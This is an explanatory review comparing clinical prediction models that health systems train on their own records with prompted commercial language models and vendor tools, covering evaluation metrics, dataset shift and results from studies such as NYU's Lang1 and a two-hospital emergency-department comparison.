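# Do clinical AI models built by health systems outperform commercial AI? What the evidence shows

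## What counts as an in-house model, and what would it mean to outperform a commercial one?

Clinical AI models take information about a patient and return something hospital staff can act on, such as the probability that the patient will die during the stay or a warning of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Some hospitals train these models on their own patients' records. Others buy them from the company that supplies their record system or from a firm that sells access to a large language model. A model trained on local records should fit local patients better, because patients, equipment and habits of care differ between hospitals. The argument for buying is that a company can spend far more on development than almost any hospital.

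Both kinds of model work from the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital patient record. Part of it is structured data, such as diagnosis codes, laboratory values, orders and admission times. The rest is clinicians' free-text notes, which look little like prose on the web. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) gives examples of undefined abbreviations, specialist vocabulary and slips such as "no evidence of evidence of fracture". The usual tool for structured data is gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the previous ones. Notes call for a language model, which can also take structured data written out as text.

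### From training a model to hosting one

A language model usually learns in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text that isn't labelled with outcomes such as death or readmission. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the pretrained model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using labelled examples, such as discharge notes tagged with whether the patient returned within 30 days. In zero-shot use, the model gets no labelled examples of the task, only a description of it in a prompt. Adding a few solved cases to the prompt is called few-shot prompting or in-context learning, and it doesn't change the parameters.

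"In-house" can refer to very different amounts of work. The expensive option is for a health system to pretrain its own language model from scratch. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, Lang1, which NYU Langone Health pretrained on 80 billion tokens of hospital notes and 627 billion tokens of internet text. A cheaper option is to start from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and either continue pretraining it on local notes or only fine-tune it. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* set out these choices for hospitals in 2023, when the commercial alternative was GPT-3. Pretraining is expensive at the start but can produce a smaller model that is cheaper to run. The model may also retain and reveal details of real patients, which is one reason hospitals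 seldom publish such models.

A hospital can also build a model that doesn't use a language model. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained gradient-boosted trees with default software settings on 28,880 records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center to predict which patients would leave hospital within 24 hours. This is an in-house model just as Lang1 is, and many more hospitals could build one like it.

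A vendor's model retrained on local data is harder to classify. The company chooses the design and inputs, and retraining fits some or all of the parameters to the hospital's records. Epic Systems, a large supplier of record systems, sells models both ready to run and with this retraining, which it calls localisation. It recommends using at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters to localise the second version of its sepsis model. Locally retrained vendor models deserve their own category because a good result for one supports the use of local data without showing that a hospital needs its own developers.

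Hosting a model does not make it in-house. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) argues for compact models that run offline on a hospital's own graphics processors, which makes sense for privacy and speed. But a downloaded model on a hospital server has the same parameters as every other copy. Similarly, Brown and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a private cloud that met US health-privacy law, but the models were still OpenAI's. Training a model on patient records, rather than only hosting it, can make a large difference to performance. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) tested the open-weight model Mistral-7B on MIMIC, a public research database of records from one Boston hospital. Prompted zero-shot, the model scored between 0.528 and 0.627 on four prediction tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and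 1 is perfect. A version with further training on patient records reached 0.887 for predicting death in intensive care.

Many medical language models are also not local, because developers trained them on medical papers and textbooks, which don't describe a particular hospital's patients. In the emergency-department benchmark, general-purpose models tended to do better than the medical ones.

### The commercial rivals

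General-purpose language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini learn mainly from general text. To get a prediction, a hospital writes the patient's details into a prompt and asks the model to estimate the risk of an outcome. In the Vanderbilt study, the prompt held a structured list of the patient's characteristics, and the model had to return a prediction and the likelihood that it was correct. Unless someone adds examples, the model has no information about how often the outcome occurs at that hospital.

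Vendor models are narrower. They run inside the record system, read structured data as staff enter it, and produce a score or an alert for one outcome. Epic's sepsis model is a familiar example. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals and then offers them to other hospitals. So a vendor model, unlike a prompted language model, has learned from real patients and their outcomes, though for most hospitals those patients were treated elsewhere.

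Companies also sell specialist products that are built for medicine but not tied to one record system. One example is Charcot, from the Brazilian company Voa Health, which is specialised for medicine in Brazilian Portuguese. *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination* (da Silva, Roeder and colleagues, 2026) compared it with nine general commercial models. A hospital in São Paulo might well prefer such a product to GPT because of its language, but the product still would not contain that hospital's records.

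These comparison models have different weaknesses, so beating one is poor evidence that an in-house model would beat the others. Beating a zero-shot language model may show only that training on labelled outcomes helps, and the vendor's model has had that kind of training too. To show that *local* training helps, a study has to compare the in-house model with one that had comparable training on patients from elsewhere.

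### What the scores measure

The most common performance measure in this literature is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Given two randomly chosen patients, one who had the outcome and one who did not, the AUROC is the probability that the model gave the higher risk to the patient who had it. Statisticians call this ability discrimination. For a yes-or-no outcome, the AUROC equals the c-statistic.

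AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but a woman who almost certainly has cancer would get a risk below 1%. AUROC therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the outcome. When ADNEX was tested on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour, it had an excellent AUROC of 0.91, but 23% more women had cancer than its probabilities implied.

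The Brier score mixes the two properties. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. When outcomes are rare, even a model that cannot tell patients apart can have a low score. If it gives every patient the average risk r, it scores r(1 − r), which is 0.25 when half the patients have the outcome, 0.09 when a tenth do, and about 0.02 when one in fifty does. The Brier score is therefore useful for comparing models on the same patients, but close to meaningless for comparing models tested on different patients.

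An alert also needs a threshold, a level of risk above which the system flags the patient. At a given threshold, sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. With a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women. Its sensitivity for cancer was 95% (414 of 434), its specificity was 64% (296 of 460), and its PPV was 72% (414 of 578). PPV is the measure that matters to a clinician looking at an alert, because sensitivity and specificity apply to patients whose diagnosis is already known.

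### One model in two hospitals

PPV is also the metric that varies most between hospitals. Suppose two hospitals each run the same model, with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, on 10,000 patients. In one hospital 2% of patients have the condition, and in the other 7% do.

| | 2% have the condition | 7% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 700 |
| Correct alerts (60% of them) | 120 | 420 |
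| Patients without it | 9,800 | 9,300 |
| False alerts (10% of them) | 980 | 930 |
| PPV | 120 / 1,100 = 11% | 420 / 1,350 = 31% |

As a formula, with prevalence standing for the share of patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Both columns describe the same model, but nurses in the low-prevalence hospital answer about nine alerts to find one sick patient, compared with about three in the other. Whether that is tolerable depends on how burdensome a false alarm is. A measure called net benefit accounts for this by weighting false alerts and subtracting them from correct ones. If clinicians would accept nine false alerts for each correct one, every false alert counts as a ninth of a correct one. The low-prevalence hospital then gains 120 − 980/9, or about 11 net correct alerts per 10,000 patients,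 and the other gains about 317. The low-prevalence hospital could therefore reasonably switch the model off even if the other keeps it.

Something similar happens with real alerts. Patel and colleagues report two University of Michigan evaluations of Epic's sepsis model at the same threshold. The AUROCs were nearly equal (0.63 and 0.62), but PPV was 12% in the evaluation where 6.6% of patients had sepsis and 8% in the one where 4.9% did. Comparing an in-house model's PPV with a figure that a vendor published from another population is therefore partly a comparison of the patients.

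The worked example also understates the difficulty in practice, because it holds sensitivity and specificity fixed. Both can change with case mix, the make-up of a hospital's patients by age, diagnosis, severity and route of arrival. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres 26% of the patients had a malignant tumour, against 10% elsewhere. The models tested had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 in the cancer centres and 0.85 to 0.93 in the others. AUROC changes partly because patients who resemble one another have similar risks, which are harder to rank. The same article cites an evaluation of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC was 0.76 on the data used to develop them and 0.64 on new patients. About a third of that fall came from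 the new patients being more alike. A drop in AUROC at a new hospital is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the model has learned something false.

Dataset shift is the wider term for any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, whether in the patients, the measurements or the link between them and the outcome. Some shifts come from changes in hospital routine, and it is hard to predict which changes will matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicts death in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, a change in how often doctors ordered two blood tests (BNP, for heart failure, and D-dimer, for clots) was associated with a fall of 0.12 in AUROC among patients with respiratory disease. The study detected no shift when two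 other hospitals replaced their test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, with a more sensitive one.

A model's predicted probabilities can become less accurate over time even if it still ranks patients by risk well. EuroSCORE predicts death after heart surgery. In an analysis of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% as surgeons operated on older patients, but actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a hospital that tracked only AUROC would have missed the widening gap between predicted and actual mortality.

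### Testing at home and away

Researchers distinguish tests by where and when the patients were treated. Internal validation uses patients from the same population as the training data, often a random fifth or tenth that the developers set aside. Temporal validation uses patients from the same institution at a later period. External validation uses patients from an institution that supplied none of the training data. Usage varies, and Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues count temporal validation as a form of external validation. Even a good external result shows only how the model performed in one place at one time.

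This distinction matters when comparing in-house and commercial models because most hospitals will test both on their own patients. That is an internal or temporal test for the in-house model but an external test for a vendor model trained elsewhere, which gives the in-house model an advantage. The comparison is still fair for deciding which model the hospital should use, since the hospital will use the chosen model on its own patients too. But it doesn't support the broader claim that hospital teams build better models than companies do, which would require testing both models at a hospital whose data trained neither. Even for the local decision, splitting patients at random favors the in-house model, because it will have trained on patients from the same months as the test patients. Testing on patients from a later period comes closer to how the model will be used after it goes live.

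### What a claim to outperform has to name

"Our model outperforms GPT" is too vague to check. A checkable claim would be "Our model had a higher AUROC than a named version of GPT, prompted zero-shot, for 30-day readmission among adults discharged from our medical wards in 2025." This specifies the task, population, period, metric and comparator, and changing any of them can change which model wins. A model can have a higher AUROC than another but worse calibration, and a language model can draft a good discharge letter but be poor at assigning billing codes. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on 35 medical benchmarks. The models scored between 0.74 and 0.85 on writing clinical notes and between 0.53 and 0.63 on administrative work. Those models are now well behind the best available, and current ones may score higher, but the unevenness across tasks is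 still a reason to distrust a single overall ranking.

A high score on a medical examination does not show that a model is the best predictor on the ward. Language models reach about 99% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US licensing examination. Each question presents a tidy case with the relevant facts already selected and one correct answer among the options, whereas a hospital needs the probability of a future event, estimated from a cluttered record. An examination score does not measure whether a model's probabilities are calibrated, or how often the condition occurs among a given hospital's patients. It also cannot be used to rank language models against the gradient-boosted trees that predict discharge at Vanderbilt, because those trees cannot process written questions.

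Models score higher on medical examinations than on tests that imitate practice, though the size of the gap is uncertain. In *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 benchmarks and found that leading models scored 84% to 90% on examination-style questions and 45% to 69% on benchmarks that imitate practice. The two groups of tests use different tasks and scoring, so their scores are not directly comparable, and many of the practice tests are themselves simulations. Bedi and colleagues note that only about 5% of published evaluations of medical language models used real patient data. Scores can also fall when people use the models. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study, models scored above 80% on examination questions relevant to a scenario, while members of the public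 who used the same models on that scenario scored below 20% in several cases. Examinations also no longer distinguish the best models from one another, which *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* attributes to scores near the ceiling. Scores on hospital records have not reached that ceiling. When Jiang and colleagues gave models from the MedQA leaderboard five prediction tasks at NYU without fine-tuning, the models did poorly on every task except predicting death in hospital.

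## Do locally trained models predict outcomes better than prompted general-purpose language models?

Locally trained models still predict outcomes clearly better than prompted language models when they have structured data and thousands of labelled patients to learn from. On clinical notes, or when a hospital has only a few dozen labelled patients, a prompted language model is often as good and sometimes better. In early 2025, the trained models seemed to be better in every setting.

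### GPT-4 against gradient-boosted trees

That impression owed a lot to a Vanderbilt comparison that Brown and colleagues published in March 2025. They predicted discharge within 24 hours using their own hospital's records, and used the MIMIC-IV dataset to predict, at emergency triage, whether a patient would go to intensive care within 24 hours. They gave 1,500 randomly chosen records from each dataset to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, first without examples and then with five similar patients and their outcomes added to the prompt.

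| | Discharge, AUROC | Discharge, Brier | Intensive care, AUROC | Intensive care, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4 with examples | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-3.5 with examples | 0.512 | 0.477 | 0.608 | 0.078 |

Gaps of 0.2 to 0.3 in AUROC are too large to be due to chance. GPT-4's Brier score for discharge was no better than the 0.25 it would have got by predicting 50% for every patient. GPT-3.5's Brier score of 0.060 for intensive care looks good only because the outcome is uncommon, and its ranking of patients was almost random.

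The inputs explain some of the gap at Vanderbilt. Most came from the record system's audit log, which records how staff use each patient's chart, and the researchers kept the 15 log features that mattered most to a preliminary version of the trees. A general-purpose model is unlikely to interpret those numbers correctly for one hospital. But the gap was even wider on the intensive-care task, which used ordinary inputs such as age, vital signs and earlier hospital stays.

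The tree models were also less affected by privacy protection. Blurring or removing patients' demographic details changed their AUROC by at most 0.003, while removing them lowered the AUROC of GPT-4 prompted with examples from 0.610 to 0.530 on the intensive-care task. This difference would matter to a hospital that has to remove such details before sending records to an outside company.

GPT-4 did do better than the trees on fairness. The researchers compared error rates and rates of positive predictions between groups defined by race, sex and age in two datasets, which made 12 comparisons. The differences between groups were smaller for GPT-4 than for the trees in all 12, or in 10 when the prompt included examples. This is a weak reason to prefer GPT-4, because a model that flagged patients at random would get a perfect score on both measures, and GPT-4's predictions were much closer to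 random than the trees' were.

### Notes changed the result

In those tests, GPT-4 received only a list of values. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on both structured data and clinical notes. It compared 15 generative language models with 11 conventional methods for structured data and with five BERT-style models. BERT-style models are older, much smaller language models that turn a passage into numbers for a classifier instead of writing text. Until recently, they were the usual choice for predicting outcomes from notes.

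The cleanest of the note-based tasks was predicting death in hospital using only what doctors and nurses wrote in the first 24 hours of an admission. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, reached an AUROC of 0.908 and GPT-5 reached 0.898, both zero-shot. GatorTron, a BERT-style model built for clinical text, reached 0.880 after fine-tuning on about 8,750 patients. Its pretraining data included notes from the same database, which should have helped it.

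The order reversed with structured data. The next table compares zero-shot GPT-5, given different parts of the MIMIC-IV record, with the best model that Zhu and colleagues trained on the structured part. The notes in this table are discharge summaries.

| AUROC | Trained model, structured data | GPT-5, structured data | GPT-5, notes | GPT-5, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.943 | 0.813 | 0.976 | 0.920 |
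| Readmission within 30 days | 0.825 | 0.657 | 0.863 | 0.738 |

GPT-5 did worse with the whole record than with the notes alone, so a hospital can't assume that a longer prompt will improve predictions. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the extra data diluted the strongest signals. A general-purpose model is trained on far more prose about sick people than tables of daily laboratory values, which probably explains much of the difference between the second and third columns.

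The 0.976 score for death does not really measure prediction, because clinicians write the discharge summary after the patient has left or died. The researchers deleted words such as "expired" and "deceased", but the remaining text still describes a stay that ended in death. They treat that task as document classification. Predicting readmission from the summary is a real prediction task because readmission happens after the summary is written.

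I would also not lean hard on the win over GatorTron.

The test set held 200 patients, of whom 20 died. Moving one of those 20 from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower a model's AUROC by 0.05, more than the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GatorTron. The fine-tuned models were also limited to 512 tokens of input, or roughly 380 words, while the prompted ones could take up to 8,192. GatorTron may have scored lower because its input left out most of the notes. The structured-data result for readmission is firmer, since the gap is 0.17 and 53 of the 200 patients were readmitted.

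Zhu and colleagues also found that zero-shot models were generally fairer across age, sex and race than many conventional models. The zero-shot models were far more accurate than GPT-4 had been at Vanderbilt, so near-random guessing doesn't explain this result.

### Two emergency departments, two answers

MIMIC comes from a single hospital. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* (Liu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) used private records from two hospitals, Weill Cornell in New York and Vanderbilt in Nashville. The goal was to predict which patients sent home from the emergency department would return and need admission within nine days. Such returns are rare, at 1,247 of 100,000 sampled visits at Weill Cornell and 106 of 10,000 at Vanderbilt.

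The method calls the language model twice. The first call takes the notes and structured data and produces a summary of how ill the patient was. The second takes that summary and the structured data and outputs "yes" or "no" to whether the patient will return and be admitted. The risk score comes from the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no". The prompt can also include up to three similar past patients who returned and up to three who did not.

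At Weill Cornell, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with all six examples reached an AUROC of 0.746. The best local model, gradient-boosted trees trained on structured data, reached 0.723 (p = 0.044). At Vanderbilt, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini reached 0.789 without examples. Logistic regression, one of the simplest trained models, reached 0.799, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Gemini's AUROC was only slightly higher than the trees' (95% interval for the difference, 0.001 to 0.045), and that result came from the best of four prompts the researchers tried. Gemini also needed locally labeled examples to outperform the trees. Without them, its AUROC was 0.703, below theirs. Despite Gemini's higher AUROC with examples, it identified fewer of the 231 returning patients in a shared test set at the cut-offs the researchers used (164, compared with 172 for the trees).

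The local models were also at a disadvantage because they weren't given the notes. When the researchers converted the notes to numbers with a general BERT model and gave those numbers to the tree models, AUROC fell to 0.666 at Weill Cornell and rose from 0.720 to 0.765 at Vanderbilt. This is a crude way to use notes, so a fairer comparison for Gemini would have been a language model fine-tuned on the hospital's own text, such as NYU's Lang1.

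The language models take much more computing and time to run. Gemini's best-performing set-up used 17,632 tokens and 1.44 seconds per visit, or about 1.8 billion tokens for 100,000 visits. (The paper's figure of about 56,300 tokens per visit is the total for all four prompts tested.) GPT-5 mini used 7,599 tokens and 1.39 seconds. The local models trained in under three minutes on an ordinary processor, then took about a millisecond per patient.

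The summaries also pose a safety risk. About 24% of Gemini's summaries, and about 22% of those from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, contained at least one clinical fact, usually a diagnosis, that an automatic check couldn't match to the patient's record. Liu and colleagues ran this check only at Weill Cornell and regard it as a screening signal, since it can miss other kinds of made-up content. If clinicians read the summaries, these errors could matter more than a 0.02 difference in AUROC.

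Liu and colleagues suggest that the two hospitals differed because Vanderbilt's structured data already held most of the useful information, leaving little for the notes to add. Logistic regression did score higher there than at Weill Cornell (0.799 against 0.691). But the interval for the difference between GPT-5 mini and logistic regression at Vanderbilt ran from −0.176 to 0.068, and if a fifth of the visits there were set aside to test the local models, the test set held only about 21 returning patients. The hospitals also used different commercial models, because each had approved a different one. Qwen3-8B, which ran at both, trailed the best local model by 0.010 at Weill Cornell and 0.069 at Vanderbilt, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

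### Why the gap narrowed

At Vanderbilt, the language model trailed the local model by 0.218 in the 2025 study and by 0.010 in the 2026 study. Better language models are part of the reason the gap narrowed, but the two studies also predicted different outcomes from different inputs. The 2026 prompts included notes. That study also predicted which patients would return, which is hard for any model, so the local model had less room to do better.

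Prompt design strongly affected performance. Liu and colleagues also tried a simple prompt that asked only whether the patient needed admission at the first visit, and used the answer as a stand-in for the risk of return. GPT-5 mini scored 0.610 at Vanderbilt with this prompt and 0.789 with the two-step method.

Even small changes in a prompt's wording can affect results. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, used Qwen3-8B to predict death within 90 days of discharge in 11 groups of cancer patients from MIMIC-IV. Rewording the question, with the same notes and no examples, changed AUROC by 0.025 on average, which is about the size of Gemini's whole advantage at Weill Cornell.

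Where the data are structured and labels are plentiful, the gap has hardly narrowed. *GLoC-EHR* (Shin and Kim, October 2026) compared gradient-boosted trees with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three MIMIC-IV outcomes. The trees, trained on the full training set drawn from 70% of 128,350 patients, scored higher by 0.126 for death in hospital, 0.223 for a stay of more than seven days and 0.249 for readmission. Asking Llama-3.3 to reason step by step made its predictions worse. It is not a frontier model, and a newer one would probably do better.

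### How many labelled patients it takes

A hospital with only ten labelled patients should probably prompt a language model rather than train its own model. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (Bigan and Dufour, 2026) compared GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, prompted with data from 10, 20 or 50 labelled patients, with conventional models trained on the same patients. The models predicted death from sepsis, the spread of stomach cancer to the lymph nodes, and the subtype of acute leukaemia. With ten patients, the language models did about as well as the conventional models did with 50.

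The language models' advantage came from medical knowledge. When Bigan and Dufour replaced names such as "creatinine" with codes such as "C1" and rescaled the values, the models' performance fell to the level of the conventional methods. Bigan and Dufour work for TinyPred, a company with an evident interest in prediction from small datasets, but replacing the names and rescaling the values was a good control.

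The number of labels a locally trained model needs to catch up with a language model varies with the outcome. *MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) used MIMIC-IV to compare the MedJev language model with gradient-boosted trees and a simpler classifier based on word counts, each trained on 25 to 1,000 labelled cases. MedJev is an open-weight model that returns a probability instead of a written answer, and its developers had adapted it on MIMIC-IV notes. For predicting admission, the trees caught up after about 100 labels when the prediction was made two hours after arrival in the emergency department, and after about 200 when it was made at triage. The word-count classifier needed about 200 labels to catch up on long stays. Catching up on readmission took about 1,000 labels, and neither trained model caught up on death in hospital, even with 1,000.

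The next table combines results from Shin and Kim (the Llama and full-training-set columns) with those from Lee and colleagues (the other three columns). The two groups selected patients and inputs somewhat differently, so small differences between their columns mean little.

| AUROC on MIMIC-IV | Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | Qwen3.5-9B, prompted | MedJev, prompted | Trees, up to 1,000 labels | Trees, full training set |
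|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.827 | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.902 | 0.953 |
| Stay over 7 days | 0.639 | 0.664 | 0.688 | 0.719 | 0.862 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.527 | 0.650 | 0.671 | 0.684 | 0.776 |

MedJev's lead in predicting death reflects the limit on labels more than the trees' ability. About 2% of admissions in the training data ended in death, so 1,000 labelled admissions would contain only about 20 deaths. Lee and colleagues had more than 265,000 labelled admissions. Shin and Kim's trees reached 0.953 with far more data.

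Local training helps most with outcomes that depend on how a hospital runs. Lee and colleagues point out that death is closely tied to how ill a patient is, which a model can learn from medicine in general, while admission and length of stay also depend on beds, policies and local habits. The results fit this explanation. The trees beat MedJev by 0.064 and 0.081 on the two emergency admission tasks, and the word-count classifier beat it by 0.045 on length of stay, with all three intervals excluding zero.

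Extra labels seem to improve predictions less when models use notes. In the cancer study by Zhan and colleagues, zero-shot Qwen3-8B averaged 0.858, about the same as text classifiers trained on between 264 and 1,733 labelled records for each cancer. A classifier that used the model's internal state and was trained on 8,126 labelled records reached 0.868. Five thousand or more additional labels therefore improved the score by about 0.01, on a test set with 912 deaths.

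Putting labelled patients in the prompt is a less reliable way to use them. It helped Gemini at Weill Cornell but lowered GPT-5 mini's AUROC at Vanderbilt from 0.789 to 0.758. In the cancer study, adding five similar patients to the prompt lowered AUROC by 0.034, and swapping the outcomes among those five made no detectable difference. The examples did raise accuracy, because they made the model predict death less often.

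### Zero-shot probabilities still need local labels

A language model that ranks patients well can still greatly overestimate their risk. MedJev's average predicted risk of death was 31%, but 2.6% of the patients died. In the cancer study, Qwen3-8B with its original prompt predicted death for 69% of patients, but 16% died. The ClinicRealm results show the same tendency. In 100 randomly chosen cases that clinicians reviewed, the language models had flagged 75 patients and were wrong about 60 of them.

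Other models err in the opposite direction, missing most deaths. *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (Hou, Fang and Wang, 2026) reports results for Claude 3.5, now an old model, on 986 MIMIC patients, 19% of whom died. The model identified 2.7% of the deaths without examples in the prompt and 15.8% with them. Three conventional neural networks identified between 43% and 58%. A hospital can't know in advance which way a new model will err.

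The correction is simple, but it requires local data. Lee and colleagues fitted a two-parameter correction that stretches and shifts MedJev's scores without changing the order of the patients. With 50 labelled admissions, the average gap between predicted and observed risk of death fell from 0.286 to about 0.03. At that death rate, though, 50 ordinary admissions would include only one or two deaths, so 50 may be too few for a hospital to rely on. In the cancer study, using labelled patients to choose a better cut-off raised accuracy from 75% to 86.5%, more than adding examples did.

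A hospital that wants usable alerts from a "zero-shot" model will still need some labelled patient records. With enough of them, it could fine-tune a language model instead. Hou and colleagues list a model fine-tuned on MIMIC outcomes that identified 73% of the deaths, more than any of the conventional networks.

### Could the commercial models have seen the answers?

Most of these comparisons use MIMIC, and researchers worldwide hold copies of it. Access requires an agreement that restricts sharing, so the records should not be in a commercial model's training data. But companies don't publish full lists of their training data, so outsiders can't rule out that the records were included. A model that had memorised a patient's notes might recall the outcome instead of predicting it.

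Several results suggest that memorisation isn't the main explanation. GPT-4 did no better on public MIMIC records than on Vanderbilt's private ones. GPT-5 scored only 0.657 for readmission from structured MIMIC data, which would be surprising if it had memorised those records. Bigan and Dufour chose datasets published after their models' training data ended, and the language models kept their advantage when few labels were available. Memorisation may still have affected the discharge-summary results, since language models memorise text best.

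We know MedJev was exposed to MIMIC-IV data because its developers adapted it on notes from that dataset. If those notes included test patients' discharge summaries, MedJev was trained on text describing how some of their stays ended. Qwen3.5-9B, the general-purpose model MedJev was derived from, did not have this extra training. It scored 0.899 for predicting death in hospital, level with the trees trained on up to 1,000 labels and below MedJev's 0.926.

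The study by Liu and colleagues avoids the problem by using private records from Weill Cornell and Vanderbilt, which makes it more informative than its modest size suggests. Its commercial models date from 2025, as does GPT-5, which Zhu and colleagues tested that September, and no comparison here includes a newer one. Stronger models released since then may well have closed more of the gap on structured data, but a hospital would have to test them on its own patients to find out.

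## Do language models trained on a hospital's own notes beat general ones?

At NYU Langone Health, models trained on the hospital's own notes beat general ones on all five tasks its researchers have tested. But most of their advantage over prompted models came from fine-tuning on NYU's labelled cases, which a hospital can also do with someone else's model. Pretraining on NYU's notes added roughly another 0.01 to 0.05 in AUROC.

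The case for clinical language models was strong in the days of GPT-3. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* reported that clinical models with 345 million parameters did much better than larger general models prompted with examples. GatorTron, the BERT-style model that DeepSeek-R1 outperformed on MIMIC notes, is also that size. Zhu and colleagues list its pretraining text as University of Florida Health's records, MIMIC notes, PubMed and Wikipedia, so few hospitals outside that health system could count GatorTron as an in-house model.

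### NYUTron

NYU's first model was NYUTron, a BERT-style model with 109 million parameters. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, pretrained it on 7.25 million notes about 387,144 patients, written at four hospitals between 2011 and 2020. They hid 15% of the tokens in the notes and trained the model to fill them in. They then fine-tuned it for five tasks: readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, length of stay, denial of the insurance claim, and the Charlson comorbidity index, a score for chronic illness.

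NYUTron's AUROC ranged from 0.787 for length of stay to 0.949 for death. On the four tasks with a structured-data comparison, it scored 5 to 15 points higher than gradient-boosted trees. The trees would have been harder to beat with a full structured record, but they were given few inputs. For readmission, they had only the four used in an older risk score called LACE: length of stay, whether the admission was acute, comorbidity, and recent emergency visits.

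A trial from January to April 2022 ran NYUTron on discharge notes as doctors signed them, without anyone acting on its predictions. Its AUROC for readmission was 0.787, compared with 0.841 on randomly held-out patients from the training period. It caught 2,692 of 3,271 readmissions (82%) with a PPV of 21%, which implies that it flagged about 13,000 of the 29,286 discharges, or 45%. That is far too many for a hospital to give each patient much extra help. Six physicians reviewed 100 of the readmissions it had caught and judged 27 preventable.

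### How NYU built Lang1

Lang1 followed in November 2025, in versions with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It produces text one token at a time, as GPT does, so one model can answer different questions.

Jiang and colleagues pretrained Lang1 on 80 billion tokens of clinical text and 627 billion tokens of web text, drawing equally from each. The clinical text came from 180 million notes about 11.7 million patients, written from 2003 to 2023. The 1-billion-parameter version, Lang1-1B, trained on about 315 billion tokens, so it went through the notes roughly twice but covered only a quarter of the web text. The computing would cost about $180,000 at cloud prices.

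For fine-tuning, the team turned each labelled case into a multiple-choice question. The model receives the note, a question such as whether the patient will return within 30 days, and lettered answers. Training makes the correct letter more probable. As in the Weill Cornell and Vanderbilt study, the predicted risk comes from the probabilities the model gives to the answers. The team had 362,259 labelled discharge notes for readmission, but only 41,842 labelled notes for insurance denial.

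NYU's test, ReMedE, covers the same five tasks as NYUTron's. Its patients are from 2024, after the last note used in pretraining and about two years or more after the last labelled training case, which makes it a demanding temporal validation. It is also large, with 97,586 notes for readmission alone.

### Death was easy, insurance denial was not

Lang1-1B came first on every task. Jiang and colleagues report that it beat fine-tuned general models by 3.64 to 6.75 points, and the best zero-shot result by between 1.66 points (for death) and 23.66 points (for insurance denial). In a March 2026 revision of the paper, they give averages over the five tasks: 0.852 for Lang1-1B, 0.805 for a fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama, 0.725 for zero-shot DeepSeek R1 and 0.595 for zero-shot GPT-4o. They also report in the revision that the fine-tuned Lang1 models were well calibrated.

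Model size made surprisingly little difference. The 7-billion-parameter Lang1 was barely better than the 1-billion-parameter version, and NYUTron, with about a ninth of Lang1-1B's parameters, had only a slightly lower average score.

The difference between the results for death and insurance denial matches the MedJev study, where local training helped most with outcomes that depend on how a hospital runs. DeepSeek R1 reached 0.942 for death without any NYU cases. But whether an insurer refuses a claim depends on the insurer's rules and how the hospital documents care, and little of that information is on the web.

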